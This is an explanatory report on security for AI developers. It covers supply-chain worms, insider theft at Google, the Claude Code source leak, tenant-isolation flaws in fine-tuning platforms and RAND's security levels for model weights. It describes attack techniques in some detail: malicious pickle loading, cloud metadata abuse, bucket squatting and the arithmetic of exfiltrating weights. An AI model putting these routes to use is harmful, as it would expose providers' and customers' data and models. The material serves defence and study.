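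On May 11, 2026, a self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud stole such keys. VentureBeat (2026) reports that it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a popular set of programming tools. On infected machines it searched for cloud tokens, password vaults and the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as well as the history of typed commands, where developers often paste API keys. Within hours it had spread to more than 160 other packages and to companies including the French AI developer Mistral.

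Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those infected, and the attackers took credentials from the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI had a configuration that would have blocked the download but had not yet applied it to those two devices. The company began revoking the certificates that prove its Mac software is genuine and required all desktop users to update by June 12. VentureBeat does not report what happened to the stolen credentials, so there is no public link between this theft and any reseller.

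The attack also showed that short-lived credentials can be stolen and used before they expire. TanStack's build system got a fresh token to publish its packages, so there was no permanent password to steal. The attackers instead took a token from the build machine's memory and published everything in six minutes. The packages had valid cryptographic proof of where they came from, because TanStack's own build system had produced them.

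Narrower scope for publishing tokens would have helped more than a shorter lifetime. VentureBeat recommends issuing them only to one specific branch and workflow, and waiting before installing any new package version. The security company StepSecurity detected the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have protected most users.

Attackers can also use credentials stolen from one company to break into others. In March 2026 the group believed to be behind the worm used credentials from an earlier break-in to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. They were online for about 40 minutes and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, lost four terabytes of data in the attack.

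### An engineer with permission to read

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train large AI models, and authorised him to read confidential documents about them, so he didn't have to steal anyone's credentials. On May 21, 2022, he began uploading such documents to a personal Google account. The Wire China reported from the trial that he eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages. They described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. He did not take model weights, but a rival could use designs like these to train its own models more cheaply.

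Google had many of the usual controls. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the original indictment, lists two-factor login, checks on every device, logs of file transfers and software that monitored uploads. Another system compared the location of an employee's login with the door where they used their badge.

Ding got past the upload monitoring by copying text and screenshots into the notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as the author and the original folder. Google also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, which made the search harder.

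While Ding was in China raising money for his own company, he had an intern swipe his badge at Google's office in California. Ding's laptop was connecting from China at the time, but Google didn't flag the mismatch.

Google did notice a later upload of 66 files in December 2023. An investigator called Ding on December 8 and asked whether he had another job. Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Google's logs already held records of the earlier uploads, but investigators searched them only at the end of the month, after an outsider told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. By then 19 months had passed since the first upload. The failure to check the logs on December 8 was probably the most avoidable, because checking one employee's past uploads is far easier than watching everyone's.

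Google suspended Ding's account within about an hour of the tip but did not lock his laptop until the next morning. In between, he deleted thousands of the PDF files from it. The FBI later found copies in his personal accounts, but the deletion shows that suspending an account doesn't stop someone from using files already on a device.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had failed to take reasonable measures to keep the documents secret, as the law requires for trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). They said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in dispute and that some had no confidentiality label. The indictment, by contrast, had described access as limited to employees whose work related to the subject.

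The jury rejected the defence's argument, but "reasonable" in law is a lower standard than least privilege. Narrower permissions would have let fewer people do what Ding did, but would have done less to stop Ding himself, who needed many of the documents for his job.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding wanted to make money from the government. Prosecutors also offered no evidence that he had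 passed the documents to anyone.

Ding's theft convictions stood. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he was sentenced to one year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

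### Claude Code and the gate before release

On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a public registry where programmers download software. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links the compressed code developers ship to the readable code they wrote. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that this file pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage.

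Anyone could download the archive without logging in. VentureBeat reported that it held about 513,000 lines of code in 1,906 files, including system prompts, switches for 44 features and the code that coordinates several agents. It did not contain model weights, and Anthropic said no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. The company called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach."

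The immediate cause was one missing line in a file that lists what to leave out of the package. The packaging program publishes everything not on that list. An allowlist, which names the files to include, is safer because if a developer forgets a line, the package lacks a file it needs and someone soon notices. Nobody at Anthropic reviewed the finished package before it went to the registry. An automatic size check might also have caught the mistake, since the source map alone took up 59.8 megabytes. If the archive's storage had required a login, the source map would have revealed only the archive's address.

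Anthropic removed the package promptly, but programmers had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company said it was adding measures to prevent a repeat. VentureBeat counted this as the second such leak in 13 months, so whatever Anthropic changed after the first did not reliably check every release. Days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 other files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its unreleased model Mythos.

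## From 2023: Fine-tuning services and the separation of customers

A model provider can also expose its customers' files. From 2023, a growing number of providers let businesses fine-tune hosted models on their own data. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among those that offered this or planned to. The provider then holds a customer's training data and tuned model, often on machines that also hold competitors' data and models.

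### A tuning job from upload to deletion

Suppose an insurer wants a hosted model to draft replies to claims in the company's style. The insurer puts past letters and its staff's replies into a text file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 good examples, so the file may be small enough to email.

Microsoft stores the uploaded file in the insurer's part of the Azure cloud, where neither other customers nor OpenAI can read it. Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, reads the file from storage that the insurer controls. According to AWS's *Model customization access and security*, the insurer creates a service role, an identity that the tuning job uses, with permission to read the training files and write the results. Employees who can change the training file can change how the model behaves, even without access to the model.

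Both companies encrypt stored files by default with keys they hold, but customers can use their own key instead. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes how this works in Bedrock. The insurer gives Bedrock a grant, a limited permission to use the key, which lasts as long as the tuned model exists. Other grants last only for a single operation, such as copying the model. The insurer can see each use of the key in a log, and if it withdraws permission, Bedrock can no longer open the model. But Bedrock has to decrypt the data to train on it, so the insurer's key doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the running service.

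The job runs the provider's code on the provider's machines. The insurer chooses the base model, the data and the method, and receives the name of a tuned model that it can call through the API, but never the weights. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, so one job can leave several usable models. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists commands to grant and remove permissions for each checkpoint.

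AWS lets a customer separate the roles that tune a model from those that only use it, but warns that a tuned model can repeat parts of its training data in its answers. An employee who can query the insurer's model might therefore see details from old claims even if they never had access to the file. AWS advises customers to remove confidential material before training. If some gets in by mistake, the customer has to delete the model, clean the data and train again.

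Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and Stanford HAI considers customer fine-tuning fundamentally at odds with providers' guardrails. The provider also runs the tuned model on its own machines, so it has reason to check what customers make. Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds content above a set level of harm. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, such as self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. These tests cover only a sample of what the model might do, and OpenAI tells customers to also run their own.

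Providers also limit who may tune and deploy models. Under Microsoft's standard roles, ordinary users can train a model but only owners can deploy it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can start their last jobs before January 6, 2027. OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

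Once the insurer deploys the model, its claims staff send requests through the API. Microsoft's abuse monitoring may flag some of them. Authorised Microsoft employees can read the flagged text, but they have no standing access. A team manager must approve each request for access, and the employee must use a secured workstation. If the insurer uses Microsoft's global deployment option, the tuned weights may leave the insurer's chosen region while the model is in use.

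Deletion takes several steps. AWS doesn't keep the training data after the job. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms. Deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from it, so the insurer also has to delete the tuned model and any saved checkpoints. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* states that a deployed model keeps answering requests until the customer deletes the deployment itself.

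### Small files called adapters

Providers can keep so many customers' models because most are small additions to a shared model. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft uses for its tuning service.

A language model contains many large tables of weights, called matrices. One with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67,108,864 parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The tuned model behaves as if its matrix were

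W′ = W + BA

The two thin matrices have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters, about 0.4% of the original number. The adapter's rank, 16, limits the change to 16 independent directions, which is often enough to teach a model a style or a narrow task.

Suppose a model has 300 matrices of this size and stores each parameter in two bytes. The matrices take up about 40 gigabytes, and an adapter for all of them takes up about 157 megabytes. A provider with 1,000 customers would need about 40 terabytes to store a full copy for each, but about 157 gigabytes to store their adapters, plus 40 gigabytes for one shared base model. According to *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a single base model can serve hundreds to millions of variants this way.

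The provider also saves on computing. For an input x, the machine calculates Wx + B(Ax). All customers share W, so the machine can process their requests together and add each customer's small correction, B(Ax). The serving software then has to match every request to the right adapter. If it uses the wrong one, a customer gets answers from another customer's model, possibly including the other customer's training data.

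Providers also save intermediate results in a cache to avoid processing the same opening text again. If customers share the cache, a fast answer can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists such leaks among the risks of sharing and calls for secure isolation. Separate caches prevent these leaks, but the provider must then process the same text again for each customer who sends it.

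Compressing adapters together creates a similar problem. Some methods find patterns that many customers' adapters share and store those patterns only once. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) points out that the shared part comes from private models, and that the provider must recalculate it whenever a customer joins or leaves. Its method trains the shared part only on the provider's public data.

Small files are also easier to steal. A thief could copy a 157-megabyte adapter in seconds, and a limit on outbound traffic designed to protect hundreds of gigabytes of weights would do little to stop the transfer. But an adapter works only with its base model, so an outside thief can't run it if the base is secret. If the base is a public model such as Llama, the thief can run the complete tuned model on their own hardware. A company that tunes a public model should therefore protect the adapter at least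 as carefully as the data used to train it.

Confidential computing could hide an adapter even from the cloud company that runs it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a prototype in which the adapter's owner checks an attestation of the hardware and software before releasing the decryption key, and the user does the same before sending a prompt. The prototype runs only on CPUs and was tested on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it is still far from a service for the largest models.

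### Customers who upload code

The insurer in the example uploaded only text. Other platforms let customers upload complete models or training programs, so the provider has to run customers' code on systems that also hold other customers' data. Tenant isolation is meant to stop that code from reaching other customers. A provider might put each customer's program in its own container, block most of its network connections and give it credentials for only that customer's files.

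Loading a model file can run an attacker's code. Many Python developers save models with pickle, which writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the model. These instructions can call any function, including one that opens a connection to the attacker's computer. They run while the file is loading, before any other program can check the result, and the model may then work normally. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* explains that the safetensors format can't run code. The format stores only numbers and a description of them.

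But a program that loads a safe file format can still be unsafe. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AI libraries published by Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA could run code hidden in a model file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the weights.

In 2024 Wiz, which had found the Microsoft link, tested three platforms that ran customers' code. It uploaded a private copy of GPT-2 to Hugging Face with hidden commands in the pickle file. Hugging Face scanned such files and marked the dangerous ones, but still ran them because so many users depended on the format. Once loaded, Wiz's code retrieved the identity of the machine under the container from the cloud's metadata service, which provides machines with information about themselves. This identity had more permissions than the container, so Wiz could use it to read passwords and keys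 in the shared cluster. Wiz recommended a setting that stops containers from reaching the metadata service.

Hugging Face's application hosting service isolated applications well while they were running, but not while they were being built. During the build, Wiz could reach an internal store of finished applications shared with other customers, and could replace any application in it. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal stores. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the problems and has since added Wiz's monitoring product.

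At Replicate, another company that runs customers' models, each model ran alongside a separate, trusted program called director and shared its network connection. A malicious model could therefore read director's traffic, which was unencrypted and included secret tokens. The Hacker News (2024) reported that an attacker could have seen all customers' prompts and results. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, Replicate) says the company had known it needed to encrypt this traffic, but thought its network isolation gave it more time. Replicate removed the models' special network permissions on February 2, within a day of talking to Wiz, and has encrypted the traffic since February 20. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

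SAP's AI Core service let customers run their own training jobs, so Wiz didn't need to hide any code. A network filter blocked the jobs from the internal network but exempted its own user account, and SAP let customers run jobs under that account's ID number. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes shared drives behind the filter that needed no password and held training data and code sorted by customer. An administration service without a login gave Wiz control of the whole cluster and access to customers' passwords for other cloud services. SAP's first fix took three weeks, and Wiz got past it 12 days later. SAP finished the repairs in May, almost four months after the first report, and no customer data was compromised.

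Most of the damage from these attacks was possible because internal services gave access to anything that could reach them, and none of the attacks had to break encryption. If SAP's drives had required a password, the faulty filter would have been a minor problem.

### Failures in 2025 and 2026

Wiz later got into Replicate again, this time through a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how a malicious container could open files on the machine running it. At Replicate, those files included the password for a central queue that carried customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean, they included credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to models, source code and customers' secrets.

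In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reported another flaw in the same toolkit. A setup program with full control of the host machine accepted settings from the container it was preparing. With a three-line container description, an attacker could take over the machine and reach every other customer's data on it. NVIDIA fixed both flaws, but many clouds depend on the toolkit, so one mistake in it can affect all of them. Wiz advises providers to add a stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer or gVisor, which OpenAI uses for its riskier tasks. A provider that does this loses some of the savings from sharing machines between customers.

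Attackers can also replace a model before the platform reads it. Storage folder names in Google's cloud are unique across all customers. When a developer uploaded a model to Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, without choosing a folder, Google's software built a folder name from the customer's project name and region. It used any existing folder with that name without checking who owned it. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* shows how an attacker could create the folder first and receive the developer's model. Unit 42's program replaced the uploaded model with a malicious one in about 1.4 seconds, before the platform read it at about 2.5 seconds.

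Unit 42 reported this on March 5, 2026. Google added a random part to the name on March 31 and an ownership check on April 15. A customer could have avoided the attack by choosing its own folder. Checking a signature when the model loaded would also have exposed the swap.

Unit 42 found that model catalogues on Microsoft's and Google's platforms fetched some models from Hugging Face by name, even after the original owner had deleted or transferred them. Someone else could then take over the name and supply a different model. In June 2026, SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* reported that customers of Dify, a platform for building AI applications, could read other customers' private chats and preview their documents.

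Most of these findings come from companies that sell cloud security and benefit from alarming headlines, but the platforms confirmed and fixed the flaws. The researchers were testing what an attacker could do, and there is no public evidence that criminals used these flaws to steal tuned models.

### Tuning inside an organisation

A company can have the same problem between its own teams. In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described a malicious model that Unit 42 had deployed in its own test project on Vertex AI. The model could copy every other model deployed in that project, including the adapters of tuned language models, for which Google had disabled the export button. An engineer who tried out a model from the internet could therefore have exposed the company's confidential models in the same project. Google fixed the flaw, and Unit 42 advised companies to keep development and testing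 separate from production.

For the insurer, a sound layout would have four cloud accounts:

| Account | What it holds | Who or what may enter | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Original claims | The claims department's data owners | An approved, masked extract |
| Tuning | The extract, the base model and new adapters | Machine-learning engineers and the tuning job | New adapters, for testing |
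| Test | New adapters and test questions | Evaluators who did not train the model | Test results and an approved adapter |
| Production | Signed adapters | The serving program and a few operations engineers | Answers to staff |

The data owner decides which claims the engineers may use. RAND recommends anonymising data, replacing names with codes and using no more data than the task needs. The insurer could remove names, addresses and policy numbers automatically, then have someone read a sample. A letter about an unusual accident may still identify the person in it, so the extract remains confidential even after these details are removed. The logs should record who approved the extract and when to delete it.

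The tuning job needs its own service role, with permission to read the extract and write adapters to one folder. Default roles are often much broader. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* found that the default identity of an AI agent on Vertex AI could read all the files its owner stored in the same project. Google now recommends that customers create a dedicated identity with only the permissions the agent needs. AWS News' *Security best practices to consider while fine tuning models in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) also lists private network connections, which let the tuning job reach storage without using the public internet.

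The tuning account should have no credentials for production and no network connection to it. With this separation, malicious code in a training job can still steal the extract or spoil an adapter, but it can't change the model that the claims staff are using. If engineers bring in a public base model, they should use safetensors, scan the files and record the exact version by its hash, because the same name can later point to a different model.

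Evaluators then test the new adapter for quality and safety. They can also give it the beginnings of some training letters to see whether it completes them from memory. If the adapter passes, someone who didn't train it approves it, and an automated pipeline signs it. The signature should cover the adapter, the exact base model and the settings, because the same adapter can behave differently on another base. Production fetches the signed package, so the tuning job never has to push files there.

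This takes time and money. The insurer has to maintain four sets of permissions and pay for some duplicate machines and storage. Masking takes work and can remove details the model needed to learn. When the model makes a strange mistake in production, the engineers have to request an approved copy of the conversation that caused it instead of opening it directly, so a repair that once took an afternoon may take several days.

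AWS's *Security controls for the development stage* suggests starting with light controls so that teams can experiment, and adding stricter ones later. That works while the engineers use invented letters, but the stricter controls should be in place before they use real claims.

The organisation can reduce some of the later work by training a separate adapter for each group of data. *SEQR* (2025) describes an earlier system, AdapterSwap, that gives each user only the adapters they are allowed to use. If the insurer has to remove a customer's records, it can retrain only the adapter that learned from them. However, each adapter learns from less data, and a question that involves several groups may need several adapters at once.

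A small company may not have enough people for all of this. It could use a hosted service that accepts only text, keep tuning and production in separate accounts, and have a second person approve each new model. Masking is still worth doing, because neither account separation nor approval stops a model from repeating a customer's name to an authorized user.

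## 2024: RAND's security levels for model weights

How much protection a company's model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) offers a common scale of security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND focused on weights because someone who steals them can avoid nearly all the expense of building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. The weights of leading models took up terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read them, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, or basic design.

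### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the others included government security specialists and people who study insider threats. RAND also collected published accounts of real attacks.

The team first sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same classes in 2026.

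| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation |
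| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation |

An insider has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access. RAND put both in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

The team then listed 38 attack routes, most of which had succeeded against real systems. RAND included a few others because most of the experts who commented expected them soon, or because several experts knew of secret cases. The experts rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route on a scale of 1 to 5. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states.

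Finally, RAND placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attacker scored above 1 on the attack it blocks, then adjusted the results with the experts. The scores are rough, since most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, so the scores estimate what each attacker can do against weak defences. The claim that SL4 would stop an intelligence agency rests on expert judgement and has not been tested.

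### Ways to reach the weights

RAND's nine categories of attack cover malicious code, stolen credentials, flaws in the access control system, ways around that system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to networks (such as wiretaps), physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence. Many of these attacks start far from the machine that holds the weights.

The theft at the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer. Attackers recorded the employee's typing by exploiting a flaw in the computer's media software, for which a patch had been available for more than two years. They then used the captured password to access sensitive company material.

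Attackers got around Uber's main defences by taking user data from database backups, which the company kept in a non-production environment with weaker security. The equivalent at an AI company might be a checkpoint that a researcher copied for an experiment and forgot about.

Attackers can also gain physical access by ordinary means. At the bank Sumitomo Mitsui in London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners attached devices to computers to record what people typed. The thieves who stole customer data from the American retailer Target used the network access of one of its suppliers, a heating and ventilation contractor.

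In human intelligence operations, spies can often recruit insiders without threats or large bribes by pretending to be someone else. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might give files to someone posing as a campaigner for slowing it down, without knowing that they will go to a foreign government.

One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to have no link to the outside world still made unintended connections about 300 times a year.

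### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The numbers are RAND's examples. RAND described the lists as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard.

| Level and attacker | Storage | Copies | Interfaces | Staff access | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted, mostly in cloud data centres | No limit | Ordinary access controls and a log | Relevant groups of employees | Modern devices that resist malicious code |
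| SL2: professional opportunists (OC2) | Servers only, never laptops | The company blocks or regularly searches for stray copies | Internal network or an encrypted link to it | Relevant development team, with hardware security keys | Every device on the network visible to the security team |
| SL3: crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few centrally managed places | Each new copy needs approval from several people | Only interfaces that make copying difficult | At most 100 people with limited output, 50 in a sealed room, 20 able to make copies | Machines shared with no other organisation |
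| SL4: standard state operations (OC4) | Physically separate systems | Every copy inside such a system | Simple, specialised devices on every outside connection | Neither one person nor a pair can enter without further approval | Physical limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5: top-priority state operations (OC5) | A completely isolated network, except for production | No separate numerical limit | Very few connections to the isolated network | Supervision for everyone | Mathematical checks of key components, very few trusted suppliers |

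SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practices. The FAR.AI talk *Security* described weights on researchers' laptops, so some companies may have fallen short of SL2 on an important point. SL2 is also not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

From SL3 on, a company needs independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it should hold after all the others have failed. Multiple layers are needed because attackers may have zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An attacker with two zero-days might defeat one layer, but a state with fifty could defeat several.

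SL4 also introduces a delay, for instance of 24 hours, for any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that more people can see the change. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

A developer uses the same weights in several environments, which RAND lists as training, research, internal use, the public API and, for some models, a customer's own machines. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as secure as the least protected environment. A security team can't protect a copy it doesn't know about, and removing an unnecessary copy is often cheaper than protecting it.

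Reducing the number of copies does little to protect the weights if hundreds of people can read each one, so RAND's security levels also limit what people can do with the remaining copies.

Under SL3, researchers can test a model through a server that holds the weights, accepts questions and returns text, but offers no command for reading the weights. For example, a researcher might ask an unreleased model 10,000 harmless medical questions to check whether a safety change has made it refuse them. This requires only the model's answers. Loading the checkpoint onto a research machine would give the entire model to the researcher and to anyone who took over the researcher's account.

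A similar arrangement can support fine-tuning. One function runs data through the model and returns the results of its last layer. Another accepts corrections to those results and computes the corresponding corrections to the inputs. The security team has to check such functions carefully. Even a command that returns only one weight is dangerous, because a program could call it billions of times and copy the whole model.

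Some researchers need to run code that nobody can approve in advance. For them, RAND suggests a server that accepts any code but limits the total output. If S is the amount a thief needs and R is the output limit, the theft takes at least

T = S / R

RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years.

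However, a thief may not need the full file. RAND warns that models can still work well when each weight is cut to 4 bits, and that part of a model may be dangerous by itself. If the weights are cut from 16 bits to 4 and a quarter of the model is enough, the thief needs only 62.5 gigabytes, which would take about 18 years to steal.

Individual quotas can undo this protection. RAND also suggests allowing each researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. Together, those accounts could export 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model, while RAND's suggested limit for all accounts combined is 1%. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take the 62.5 gigabytes in under six weeks. A company should therefore set the total first and divide it among its researchers.

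The burden depends on the work. If the researcher with the medical questions grades the answers on the server, 10,000 scores of four bytes each can leave the server in six minutes. An interpretability researcher may instead want the model's internal values. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte values per layer, the values for a single token total 1.3 megabytes and take more than three hours to transfer. RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability software requires full access to the weights and works with none of RAND's restricted interfaces.

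The alternative for such work is a sealed room where researchers can run any code and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring electronic devices in or out. The security relies on people being unable to memorise or write down much of a huge file. Such a room is also expensive and difficult to provide for a large staff.

The experts disagreed strongly about whether the number of people with access to weights must fall to the low tens. Some thought weights could not be secure otherwise, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about whether output limits work and how much legitimate research those limits would prevent. Narrow interfaces reduce the first disagreement because they let many people use a model while very few can copy it.

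### What companies could achieve in 2024

Existing products and practices were enough for SL1 and SL2, and the experts largely agreed on what those levels should contain. RAND also named steps that companies could take right away, many of them part of SL3: reducing the number of people authorised to access weights, setting up insider-threat programmes, and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks.

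SL4 was harder because some of the equipment it required was immature. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could meet its storage rules. The experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for production and lacked protection against physical attacks.

RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Serving customers was a particular problem because a production model has to answer requests from the internet while its weights stay inaccessible. RAND recommended developing specialised hardware for this and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

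RAND warned that some of the work could take years. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development, and puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which fits a five-year estimate counted from 2024. Both timelines depend on companies starting early, because they can't build a secure data centre quickly.

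### Extending the scale to research know-how

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to know-how such as training methods, model designs and ways of selecting data. They consulted 20 experts through a 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews. They list 44 attack routes in the same nine categories. Six are specific to know-how, including drawing a researcher out in conversation, approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

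Know-how is harder to confine than weights, mainly because it takes up so little space. A 200-word description of a training method is a little over a kilobyte and could leave through the server with the 400-kilobyte limit in about ten seconds. A person who remembers the method needs no computer to take it, and departing employees still know it after the company cancels their accounts. Many employees need to know a method to use it, and outsiders can sometimes infer it from how a product behaves.

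Stolen know-how is also useful in a different way from stolen weights. A training method is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a rival that has all three can use the method to train every later model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts foreign travel and bans AI coding assistants that don't run on its own machines. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on the protected know-how, and the company provides living quarters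 on site.

These rules would change research more than the rules for weights would. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent. The company's own AI tools can also undermine the compartments, such as when a coding assistant with access to all the company's code might reveal a secret method to someone not permitted to see it.

The experts mostly agreed that compartments were necessary but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Several with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that these were worth the cost, while those from intelligence work mostly considered them essential for defending against states. A company can choose different levels for different assets. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its know-how at ISL2, although anyone who obtained the weights could learn some of the methods from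 them.

### Whether a level can promise security

No list of measures can guarantee that a determined state will fail. Even a defence that stops 90% of attempts has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts. RAND's information about state operations is also incomplete, because most of the advanced ones never become public. Some of the experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 was enough against everyone.

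RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority (OC5) operations, but not all of them. Partial protection is still useful because states have limited resources. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. If SL4 works as intended, a state has to use one of its few OC5 operations to get the weights, and may choose another target. The levels are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for certifying that a model is safe from theft.

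A company can also enforce a policy perfectly and still lose the weights because the policy is wrong. Microsoft's storage link, for example, worked as its settings allowed. RAND acknowledges that a fixed list of rules may distract a company from its actual needs.

RAND calls for testing whether someone can get the weights out, as well as whether staff follow the rules. At SL3, a skilled outside team receives the source code and an employee's credentials and tries to break in. At SL4, the company also regularly tries to smuggle weights out of its own systems. If a single layer fails its test, RAND counts the whole system as failed. These tests should expose many bad policies, but only for attacks that the testers think of and can carry out. They also cover only theft, so a company could pass every test and still sell access to someone who misuses the model.

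### Whether secrecy helps when strong models are public

Capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the case for this much security, because a thief gains little from stealing a private model if a public one is nearly as good. Secrecy then mainly protects the developer's revenue, and it hinders research.

RAND accepts that once a developer has published a model, protecting the remaining copies is pointless, so the security levels don't apply. The benefit of protecting a private model depends on its lead over public ones. If public models will catch up g months after it is finished, and a thief takes it after t months, the thief gains a lead of g − t months. For example, if a model has a six-month lead and is stolen after two months, the thief gains a four-month lead.

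A four-month lead matters more for some models than for others. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in common software, the developer can use the lead to help others repair those flaws before attackers have the same ability. If a model's main advantage is that it writes better marketing copy, its theft hurts hardly anyone but the company. The first model might justify SL4 and the second only SL2. A company could also relax protection for a model once public models overtake it.

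The fact that weaker models are public also doesn't mean a stronger one is safe to publish. RAND thinks developers should decide whether to publish each model based on its risks. A thief who posts stolen weights online takes that decision away from the developer before anyone has finished assessing those risks.

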